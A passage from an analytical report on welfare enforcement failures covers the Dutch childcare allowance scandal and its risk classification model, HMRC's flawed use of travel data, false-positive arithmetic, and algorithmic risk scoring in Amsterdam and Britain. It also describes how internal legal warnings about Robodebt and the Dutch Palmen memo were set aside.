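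In one case, a parent's childcare in 2013 cost €11,891, and the parent could prove payments of €11,775.56. The tax authorities set the allowance for the whole year at zero because the parent could not prove payment of the remaining €115.44, about 1 per cent of the cost. For an allowance of, say, €8,000, a proportionate correction would have been about €78. The court rejected the demand for repayment in April 2019, ruling that such a small difference did not show that the parent had failed to pay.

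Parents could also lose the whole allowance over paperwork. In 2011 the court ruled that an agreement did not count unless it stated the hourly rate, the number of hours a year and the duration, and without a valid agreement the parent had no right to the allowance. The court also expected the parent, the childminder and the childminding agency to sign, although Donner's advisory committee noted that the wording of the law did not require this. A parent who did not pay their share for 2008 and 2009 until 2013 had paid too late for it to count. Some childcare organisations advertised "free childcare", and parents who accepted could lose the whole allowance because they had not contributed.

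The tax authorities sometimes caused the shortfall themselves. Partway through 2014, they stopped a mother's advances while they checked her claim. She had paid for childcare from January to August but not in full for the remaining months. The authorities argued that the whole year had to count, so she would have lost the allowance even for the eight months she had paid for. The court disagreed in 2017 because the authorities had broken the rules on suspending payments.

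The authorities had reasons for being strict. They wanted to settle each year's allowance soon after the year ended, and they argued that a tolerance of, for example, 5 per cent would be arbitrary and that parents might exploit it. They disregarded rounding differences, and they did not hold missing evidence against a parent if they had kept the parent's papers for at least three years without acting. But they had no general way to make exceptions. The Council of State had recommended a hardship clause in 2004, and the cabinet rejected it, in effect because the benefits department was supposed to process claims mechanically.

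### British child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped the child benefit of thousands of eligible families in 2025 because of incomplete travel records. Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. HMRC may hear nothing from a family from a child's birth until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years after a parent moves abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how HMRC tried to find these parents and what went wrong.

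HMRC had its benefit records checked against Home Office travel data to find people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The data came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who never boarded, and they did not cover ferries or trains. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland would seem never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where a person lived.

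In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that a person still worked in the UK. This removed 12 per cent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, decided the check was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The comparison also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

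HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Families then had a month to prove they lived in the UK, with return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply.

By October HMRC had suspended the benefit of 23,794 claimants. One of them, Simon Pilbrow, had flown from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day family holiday in 2023. HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported that HMRC contacted Sharna Vincent's family two years after they had cancelled a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because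 of a serious illness.

HMRC brought back a simpler version of the payroll check at the end of October and restored 5,327 payments automatically. Its own records had therefore contained good evidence for more than a fifth of the people whose payments it had suspended. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), later told a parliamentary committee that, in the results up to 27 July 2026, about 14,400 people were eligible and 9,300, or 39 per cent, were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible.

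Both national totals are somewhat uncertain. HMRC had started letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so the 14,400 may include some who did not qualify. The 9,300 presumably include people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible. The number of ineligible cases fell from 9,600 in March as HMRC reconsidered decisions.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend or end payments. The families still had to disprove what the travel data seemed to show, so the burden of proof was reversed here too.

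### What silence can prove

Robodebt, MiDAS and HMRC all counted a missing reply against the recipient. A missing reply is strong evidence that someone owes money only if people who owe money are much less likely to answer than people who don't.

Suppose 30 per cent of the people who get a letter owe money. Suppose also that 70 per cent of them fail to reply, compared with 55 per cent of the others. About 60 per cent of all recipients then fail to reply, as in the Robodebt pilot. The share of these silent people who owe money is

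(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.55) ≈ 0.35

A missing reply raises the probability of a debt only from 30 to 35 per cent, so an agency that treats every missing reply as a debt will be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. If only 5 per cent of the people who owed nothing failed to reply, the probability would be 86 per cent, and a missing reply would be quite good evidence of a debt. Dormant online accounts, 70-question forms and requests for old payslips all make people who owe nothing less likely to reply, which pushes the real probability towards the lower figure.

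Asking recipients for proof is often reasonable, because they usually know more about their work and family than the government does, and people who apply for benefits have to show that they qualify. HMRC also thought it better to question fewer than 1 per cent of recipients than to make everyone reconfirm their eligibility. But while applicants can normally use recent documents, someone facing a debt from years ago may no longer have the documents they need, and may have to look for them after the payments have stopped.

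When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it kept using the travel data but restored the payroll check at the start and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. It also gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of nearly 4,100 new cases and found almost half of those people ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. The final share may well be higher, since ineligible cases generally took longer to close in the first rollout.

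## How risk scoring chose whom to investigate

No agency can examine every claim closely. Risk scoring ranks people or claims by the estimated likelihood of error or fraud, and staff investigate the ones at the top. The score determines who has to find old contracts and bank statements, not what they owe. Under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, though, a parent with one gap in those papers could lose a whole year's allowance.

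### The Dutch risk classification model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare allowance and housing benefit its staff should check by hand. The finance ministry later explained to parliament how the model worked (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

Staff gave the software thousands of applications that they had already checked and found correct or incorrect. The software calculated which characteristics, or indicators, distinguished the two groups. If errors were more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from the parent's home, for instance, a longer distance would add to the score. The dozens of indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. A parent who paid only a small part of the childcare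 costs often got a much higher score, because staff had found more errors in such applications.

Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), cites an employee who said they checked the top 100 each month. The ministry wrote that the number depended on how many staff were available.

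A high score put the decision on hold. New applicants received nothing until the check was finished, which sometimes took months. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. If the caseworker noticed something wrong, the parent had to send documents. The department wrongly cut the allowance when documents didn't arrive or when it failed to record them properly.

The caseworker knew neither the score nor the reason for it. This may have protected some applicants, since a caseworker who sees a high score may expect to find fraud. But it also meant the caseworker couldn't tell a parent what had looked wrong. When the department designed a replacement model in 2020, it planned to give both the caseworker and the applicant the reason for a score.

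The department found that single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare allowance. The Ministerie van Financiën attributed this partly to people on low incomes receiving the largest allowances, but it could not rule out bias. The department had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but it did not properly examine the overall pattern of selections until late 2019, just as it stopped using the model.

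*The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal, which probably overstates its part. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 8,000 over its entire period of use, far fewer than the tens of thousands of families the article reports as falsely accused. The group-wide fraud actions and the repayment rules caused much of the harm without the model.

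### Nationality and the blacklist

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The department included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud, and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from foreign nationals. On a scorecard from May 2018, it either added 8 points or subtracted 1. The 8 points presumably went to applicants without Dutch nationality, since the department's director testified that lacking it raised the risk. Applications also got 8 points if the nationality was missing or unknown. Nationality alone could not produce a high score.

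The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator as early as 2013. After hearing the department's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could have a discriminatory effect. The department dropped the indicator for childcare allowance in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The indicator still helped slightly for housing benefit, where the department removed it after April 2019.

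In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. Many foreign nationals qualify for the allowance, such as EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and others with a valid residence permit. The indicator added the same points for them as for foreigners who did not qualify. Combining nationality with registration or residence status would have predicted eligibility better and relied less on nationality. The authority therefore considered the indicator, as used, neither necessary nor justified.

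It did not find racial discrimination, because it could not establish that the department had intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that effect. It also held that the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply to the model, because a staff member assessed each selected application.

Staff also used nationality outside the model. From July 2013 they counted applications per nationality every month to spot unusual increases. In one fraud investigation they requested data on all applicants with Ghanaian nationality, and in another on those with Bulgarian nationality. The authority found these practices discriminatory too. The department committed a third violation by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which have no bearing on the right to the allowance.

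The ministry accepted the conclusions. In December 2021 the authority fined it €2.75 million, Computable reported. In April 2022 the authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, the tax authorities' blacklist of people they suspected of fraud.

The second parliamentary committee found similar problems across social security and benefits. According to the Tweede Kamer summary of its 2024 report, agencies had disregarded the legal limits on using people's data, which made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment. Agencies made the harm worse by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores.

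### Why most flags can be wrong

A model can be good at finding fraud and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and a model flags 5,000 claims, including half of the fraudulent ones. Then 1,000 flags are right and 4,000 are false positives, so four out of five people under investigation have not committed fraud.

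The model in this example wrongly flags only about 4 per cent of honest claimants (4,000 out of 98,000). But there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so a small percentage of them is still a large number. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *r* the share of fraud that the model catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

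*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on the base rate, *p*. In the table, *r* stays at 50 per cent and *f* at about 4.1 per cent, again for 100,000 claims.

| Fraudulent claims | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 7% | 3,500 | about 3,800 | 48% |
| 50% | 25,000 | about 2,040 | 92% |

If a developer tests a model on old investigation files, where perhaps half the cases involved a real problem, the model will perform much better in the test than it will on the agency's ordinary claims.

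Checking 5,000 claims at random would find only about 100 of the frauds in the first example, so the model is ten times better than chance. Whether 4,000 false positives are acceptable depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. A phone call is a minor nuisance, but a parent who goes months without childcare allowance may lose their job.

### Learning from its own selections

The Dutch department kept adding to its training examples, partly with applications that the model itself had selected. This can preserve an early mistake. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims each of types A and B, and 5 per cent of each type contain errors. Because of some old fraud cases, the model gives type A higher scores. Staff check 1,000 claims of type A and none of type B, so the 50 errors they find are all in type A.

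If the agency treats unchecked claims as correct, the next model will rate type B as free of errors. If it uses only the checked claims, it learns nothing about type B and has no reason to revise its first guess. If staff had instead checked 500 random claims of each type, they would have found about 25 errors in each and seen that the two were equally risky.

Feedback can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it. The Dutch nationality indicator led staff to check many foreign nationals, and a growing number of their applications turned out to be correct. As these examples accumulated, the model gave nationality less and less weight. But data from cases the model selected can correct only excessive suspicion, because those cases leave out people it wrongly scored as low risk. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote that staff also assessed some randomly chosen applications over the years, which would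 have helped if there were enough of them.

Random sampling doesn't correct wrong labels. When the department cut an allowance because it had lost a parent's documents, the application was presumably labelled incorrect. A model trained on such cases will learn to find people who have trouble with paperwork, whether or not they are entitled to the money.

### Rotterdam and the student grants

Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to call in for a re-examination. One of its variables was low literacy. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that this variable could act as a proxy for another characteristic, such as ethnic background, and so lead to biased results. It also criticised the city for never evaluating whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Recipients could not find out how the model had contributed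 to their selection.

Rotterdam replied that the model only estimated risk and did not detect fraud, according to parliamentary answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021). This is true of any risk score, but people still had to come in for a re-examination because of the estimate. The city later told journalists that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It has since stopped using it.

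A risk profile can discriminate without machine learning. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, wrote its own profile to find students who claimed the grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The profile used age, type of education and the distance to the parents' address. DUO investigated students with a migration background more often, although the profile did not include their origin. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

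### Amsterdam's test

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the investigations they started found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

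Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city shared the model and its aggregate results with reporters, who published a technical analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It includes these figures for the original model:

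| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in these data needed investigation, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When two groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot be equally fair on every measure. The difference may be partly a result of how the applications were labelled, since the city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement.

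Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In training, the city gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had needed investigation, and more weight to those whose applications had not. This removed most of the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but it made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the model had already been more likely to flag wrongly. In internal tests, the new version was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

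In mid-2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €535,000.

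The model probably flagged extra applications because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance, given so few applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing.

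The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after its own pilot found that the model was not better.

### The British model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to find fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The department mixes randomly chosen requests with those the model rates as high-risk, and the staff who review them don't know which are which, so the two groups can be compared fairly. In 2024 to 2025, the model was about three times as effective as random selection, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

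That is a real improvement, but it would still leave many false positives. If 5 per cent of requests were fraudulent, a model three times as good as chance would be right about only 15 per cent of the people it flagged. A wrong flag does fairly little harm here, since people typically waited one extra day when staff approved their flagged requests.

The department compared how often the model flagged each group with how often staff rejected the flagged requests. Both rates were higher for people under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44, which suggests that the model had detected a real difference in risk. The model also flagged older groups more often, but those flags were less often correct. It flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff rejected the flagged requests of both groups at the same rate. This is equal treatment on the last measure in Amsterdam's table, but not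 on the measure Amsterdam chose, because a larger share of all non-UK nationals were wrongly flagged.

DWP saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. The evidence supports the decision to retrain more than it supports DWP's view of the discrimination risk. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. DWP also counted a flag as correct whenever staff rejected the request, so wrongful rejections would make the model look more accurate than it was.

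Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter without further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

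### The case for scoring

An agency that stops using risk scores needs another way to decide whom to investigate. It could check everyone, as Amsterdam did until 2007 by visiting every applicant at home, but this burdens every honest applicant. Random selection treats people equally but finds little fraud. Caseworkers can rely on their experience, but their choices may also be biased, and agencies rarely measure that bias.

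While building Smart Check, Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than foreigners. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that ending the pilot was also a decision to return to a biased process. The Pulitzer Center reported that the city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare system but had postponed it several times.

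The British results are good evidence that a score can beat random selection, and Amsterdam's pilot is some evidence that it may not beat experienced staff. Neither is much evidence about the Dutch tax authorities' model, which used different data and whose flags led to different actions. A model also applies the same bias to every claim, while caseworkers' biases may differ and partly cancel out. But an agency can test a model on thousands of cases before using it, which is hard to do with a caseworker's intuition.

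Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thought no amount of testing could make Smart Check acceptable. De Zwart argued that correcting a bias against migrants in general might leave a bias against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, that the city would have trouble detecting. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Anyone it identified by mistake would presumably receive an unnecessary letter.

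## How warnings inside government were set aside

Officials in Australia and the Netherlands described the central faults of these schemes in writing years before anyone stopped the schemes. Australian government lawyers advised in 2014, months before Robodebt began, that averaged income might not be a lawful basis for a debt. In March 2017, the Dutch benefits department's own legal coordinator told its managers in a memo that the department had treated parents wrongly. The Dutch parliament received the full text of the memo in December 2020.

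Officials reworded some warnings before passing them to their superiors, left others in draft, and answered others with reassurance. Some officials avoided asking for legal advice they expected to dislike. Some people who gave warnings lost influence or left.

### How the legal objection disappeared

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, and the Department of Social Services handled law and policy. In June 2014 the compliance branch of Human Services wrote that the law did not prevent averaging, citing a section of the Social Security Act that allows a form of averaging only in specific circumstances. Holmes called the branch's reading a complete misunderstanding, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, who developed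 the idea, were not lawyers, and Holmes found no evidence that they knew at that point that the plan was unlawful.

Staff at Social Services saw the problem quickly. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, wrote that the department would not support the plan because the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists this and many other internal warnings. The department's lawyers, among them Anne Pulford, advised that a debt based on "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager, strongly advised deputy secretary Serena Wilson against the plan. Wilson promised to tell Finn Pratt, the head of the department, and Holmes accepted that she did, probably in general terms. When Pratt read Whitecross's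 email at the commission, he called it excellent advice.

The warning reached the top of Social Services but was not passed on effectively to Human Services or to ministers. On 20 January, Social Services sent Human Services a list of its objections. Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge of compliance, forwarded the list to two colleagues, Britton and Ryman, marked "DO NOT FORWARD". Britton and Ryman drafted a reply, which all three later admitted did not sensibly answer the legal advice. By 23 January, Withnell had removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", and the need for new legislation, from the draft brief for Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services.

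Social Services also weakened its own objections. Murray Kimber, a branch manager, wrote in a draft email that the plan "fundamentally changes" how the system assessed income and that current law did not support it. Later versions omitted that language. Catherine Halbert, standing in for Wilson, softened the introduction to the brief.

The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February mentioned that the law would have to change, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. Within a week the need for legislation was in question again. On 26 February Wilson told her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, that officials could not change how they calculated income without new legislation. The next day Withnell assured Kimber and another Social Services official that a revised plan would not use averaging.

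That was false, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled the two officials and, through them, their department. The evidence included a brief on the pilot that Withnell edited in July 2015, which recorded that Human Services was using matched tax data to raise debts against people who did not reply. When asked about this passage, Withnell suggested in effect that he must have missed it.

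After 27 February, Social Services had an assurance that seemed to meet its objection. Pratt signed off on the proposal, and it went to the cabinet committee on 25 March. The committee's papers did not mention averaging, a legal obstacle or the 2014 advice.

### Advice nobody asked for

Human Services built and launched Robodebt without getting legal advice on it. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, pointed out in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Ryman shared her reservations but felt he had no time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought competent independent advice in early 2015 would very likely have stopped the scheme, at least until parliament changed the law.

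In January 2017, while the scheme was in the news every day, Barry Jackson, the acting head of Human Services, finally asked whether averaging was legal. Golightly and others had repeatedly told him that it was a long-standing practice. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, told officials to stop working on Jackson's request. According to Holmes, Campbell feared that an answer would reveal the scheme's unlawfulness to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was beginning an investigation.

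Later that month Golightly emailed the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, about the press coverage and wrote that she did "not [want to] scare the horses". Holmes took this to mean that Golightly wanted the department's own lawyers to confirm that averaging was lawful and did not want an outside opinion. Musolino's lawyers had come up with only weak arguments that it was lawful. Holmes found that Musolino never told the executives in writing to get independent advice, because she knew they didn't want to hear it. Holmes rejected Musolino's testimony that she had left a colleague to collate the lawyers' responses and had not read one of the key ones.

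In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful. A Human Services lawyer in the audience emailed a summary to Musolino, the department's chief counsel, while Hanks was still speaking, and Campbell, the head of the department, had a version by 8.41 that evening. The department still did not seek advice. Campbell's solicitors argued that she had not chosen inaction, because her lawyers had never proposed any action. Musolino had not given the advice because she was waiting for executives who would welcome it.

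Ministers could also have asked for the legal advice. Christian Porter, who was Minister for Social Services by 2017, relied on his general knowledge of how cabinet proposals were prepared. Holmes thought this could not rationally have satisfied him that the scheme was legal, because he did not know what the proposal had contained. She thought he should at least have told his department to produce any legal advice it held, which would have included the 2014 advice. But she did not blame Marise Payne, who was responsible for Human Services in 2015, for failing to ask, because Payne had been entitled to rely on the assurance in the cabinet proposal.

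### Advice that stayed in draft

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017. She asked to get outside advice and was refused. In July 2018 another manager, Allyson Essex, who had come to share her concerns, approved the request. The law firm Clayton Utz sent its draft advice on 14 August.

The draft was unfavourable to the scheme, and the department did little with it. In September Essex agreed that staff should prepare a submission to the minister. Around November, Lumley gave her a folder with a chronology and copies of all the legal advice on Robodebt. On 11 December Lumley wrote again to ask what had happened to it. Holmes concluded that by then nobody was doing anything with the advice. The department paid the firm's invoice but never asked for a final version, and the scheme continued for more than a year after the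 draft arrived.

Essex said she had told two senior colleagues, Nathan Williamson and Brenton Philp, about the draft. Both denied it, and Holmes believed them. Essex had not mentioned the draft in a November 2018 email to Philp about the background to Robodebt. Holmes thought Essex may have dithered until she left. Campbell had moved from Human Services to become head of Social Services in September 2017, so Essex would have had to deliver the bad news to the person who had run the scheme.

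Draft legal advice was easier to set aside because the department's legal unit let the officials who had requested it decide what to do with it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

A brief telling Campbell how few people had responded to the 2015 pilot also stopped at the draft stage. In November 2015, staff learned that it would not go to her. Holmes saw two possible explanations, neither of which reflected well on Campbell's management. Campbell may have received the results orally because she preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff may have been afraid to give her bad news.

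### The consultants' report

In February 2017 Human Services hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for A$853,859 to review how it ran compliance. The signed order listed a report among PwC's deliverables. On 10 April a consultant circulated a draft with "Final Report" in its file name. PwC worked on the project until early June. The department paid in full but never received the report.

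Holmes concluded that Campbell had decided PwC should not finish or deliver its report, because the report's account of the scheme's deficiencies would damage the department's reputation and her own. Holmes inferred this from the contract, the nearly complete draft and the payment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later asked PwC for any record of an instruction or decision not to complete the report. PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded such a decision or instruction from the department.

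Jason McNamara, who probably set the terms of the work, gave a more ordinary explanation. He testified that he was buying "arms, legs and brains" and had never been interested in written outputs. Emails from the time partly support this. The consultants sat near Golightly and McNamara, helped change the system as they went, and spent much of April on slides for the minister's office, which Golightly edited in detail. But McNamara's explanation doesn't account for the wording of the order, and PwC's staff understood they owed the department a report.

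The report might not have ended the scheme even if PwC had delivered it. The consultants' plan included a question about the legal basis of the compliance rules, but their work did not cover the accuracy of averaged debts. In March, Golightly was mainly interested in how to recover more money and spend less in the coming weeks. One consultant wrote to a colleague that the department expected to fall well short of its savings targets and seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding".

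### Reassurance

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, spent about a year trying to get an answer to her concerns. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. Macdonald reports that she described this as being asked "to commit a fraudulent act". She then took her concerns to her director. On 25 January 2017 Campbell emailed all staff to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied the same day that the change had been dramatic. Holmes found that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor had told her.

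The reassurance in Campbell's email closely resembled the sentence that Human Services had put in the cabinet proposal. Officials also repeatedly said that they used averaging only as a "last resort". In the past this had meant that a compliance officer had investigated and still lacked the facts, but under Robodebt it could mean that someone had not answered a letter.

In January 2017 Emma Kate McGuirk, a Social Services official, asked Pulford for a second legal opinion, this time on using averaging as a last resort. Pulford had helped write the 2014 advice, but she now wrote that averaged tax data could justify a debt. Holmes found that the new advice was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew it was wrong, and that pressure from McGuirk had influenced her. The department then used both opinions in an answer that misled the Ombudsman.

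Renée Leon, who took over Human Services from Campbell, asked Musolino more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful. Musolino told her that it was, and that an established principle let officials rely on the best evidence available. No such principle applies when the best available evidence doesn't prove the debt. Holmes thought Musolino feared that if she gave honest advice, she would be asked why she hadn't given it the year before.

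Ministers received similar reassurance and passed it on to the public. Officials told Michael Keenan, who became Minister for Human Services in December 2017, that the legal basis was "sound". Holmes still found that Keenan had failed to satisfy himself that his department was acting lawfully. Keenan's predecessor, Alan Tudge, had made the online system easier to use but would not reconsider averaging. Holmes accepted that Tudge felt bound by the cabinet's decision, though Tudge could have taken the problems to a more senior minister.

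Holmes found that by 4 July 2019, Keenan's successor, Stuart Robert, knew of draft advice from government lawyers that cast serious doubt on averaging. He kept defending the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert argued that ministers have to defend cabinet decisions in public. Holmes replied that nothing requires them to make false statements of fact. When her report came out, Robert welcomed it and said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*.

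The decisive advice also took months to obtain and pass on. In March 2019 the government's lawyers recommended that senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, consider the whole scheme. Preparing and delivering the brief took five months. Leon received the Solicitor-General's opinion on 24 September and gave it to Robert on 29 October. Social Services got it on 7 November, twelve days before Robert announced that averaging alone would no longer be enough to raise a debt. Holmes saw no bad faith in Leon's delay and thought it might partly reflect a culture that discouraged bad news.

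### The Dutch memo

The Dutch warning came from Sandra Palmen, who became the benefits department's first legal and technical coordinator in 2016. Her managers asked her to look at the CAF-11 case, in which the department had stopped the childcare allowance of about 300 people who used the same childminding agency. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State rejected the department's appeal in one of these parents' cases, and two days later Palmen wrote a memo. The Dutch branch of PwC, a firm that had also worked on Robodebt, later traced the memo's path for the finance ministry in *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021).

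Palmen thought the case against the agency had originally been strong. But the department had stopped parents' payments on the wrong legal ground, investigated without work instructions, and left objections unanswered for two years. She called its conduct *laakbaar* (reprehensible) and advised it to uphold the parents' complaints and compensate them.

On 13 March Palmen sent the memo to her manager, who forwarded it to another member of the management team. The second manager was alarmed, called it an exceptionally big issue, and wanted the director to see it at once, but also asked for one change. Palmen had written that nobody had consulted her about the department's appeal to the Council of State and that she would have advised against it. In the new version, this became a statement that the department could or should have made a different choice. The criticism remained, but the director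 could no longer tell from the memo that the department had bypassed its own legal coordinator.

All five members of the management team had the memo by the time they discussed it at an away day on 14 March. They set up one group to improve the department's procedures and another to seek a settlement with the parents' lawyer. The talks failed, mainly because the department insisted on receipts and other proof before paying compensation. The lawyer wanted one sum for all the clients and objected that demands for documents had caused much of the trouble. The managers responded to the warning but rejected the part of the advice that would have helped parents most.

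Nobody sent the memo to the team's secretary, who would have archived it. It also had no date, author, addressee or signature, which made it hard to find later.

Palmen's memo resurfaced on 4 June 2019, when an internal review had found the CAF-11 investigation unsound and the state secretary, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had expressed doubts earlier. Palmen sent the memo to a colleague, who passed it to three others. The next day an official asked a colleague not to circulate it or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said this was to avoid confusing the reconstruction of how the memo had circulated. Staff had mentioned the memo in a draft factsheet, but on 7 June they replaced that factsheet with one on a different subject. PwC found no clear explanation for the replacement.

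The memo then failed to come out on several occasions:

| Date | Occasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Ministry answers a freedom of information request from RTL Nieuws | Memo not included; the request covered papers sent to political leaders |
| March 2020 | Government auditors learn of the memo two days before publishing | They leave it out because it added nothing new for their question |
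| August 2020 | Palmen submits it for the parliamentary inquiry | An official holds it back because it had not reached the deputy director-general or anyone higher |
| October 2020 | Members of parliament find the old draft factsheet and ask for the memo | House gets a redacted copy on 20 October; the inquiry gets the full text on 28 October |
| 4 December 2020 | Ministry releases the full text to the House | The inquiry reports 13 days later |

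The inquiry did not receive the memo because the committee was investigating what ministers and senior officials knew, and the ministry therefore searched only for papers that had reached them. This rule was particularly unfortunate because it necessarily excluded warnings that had stopped lower down, which would help explain why the people at the top did not know.

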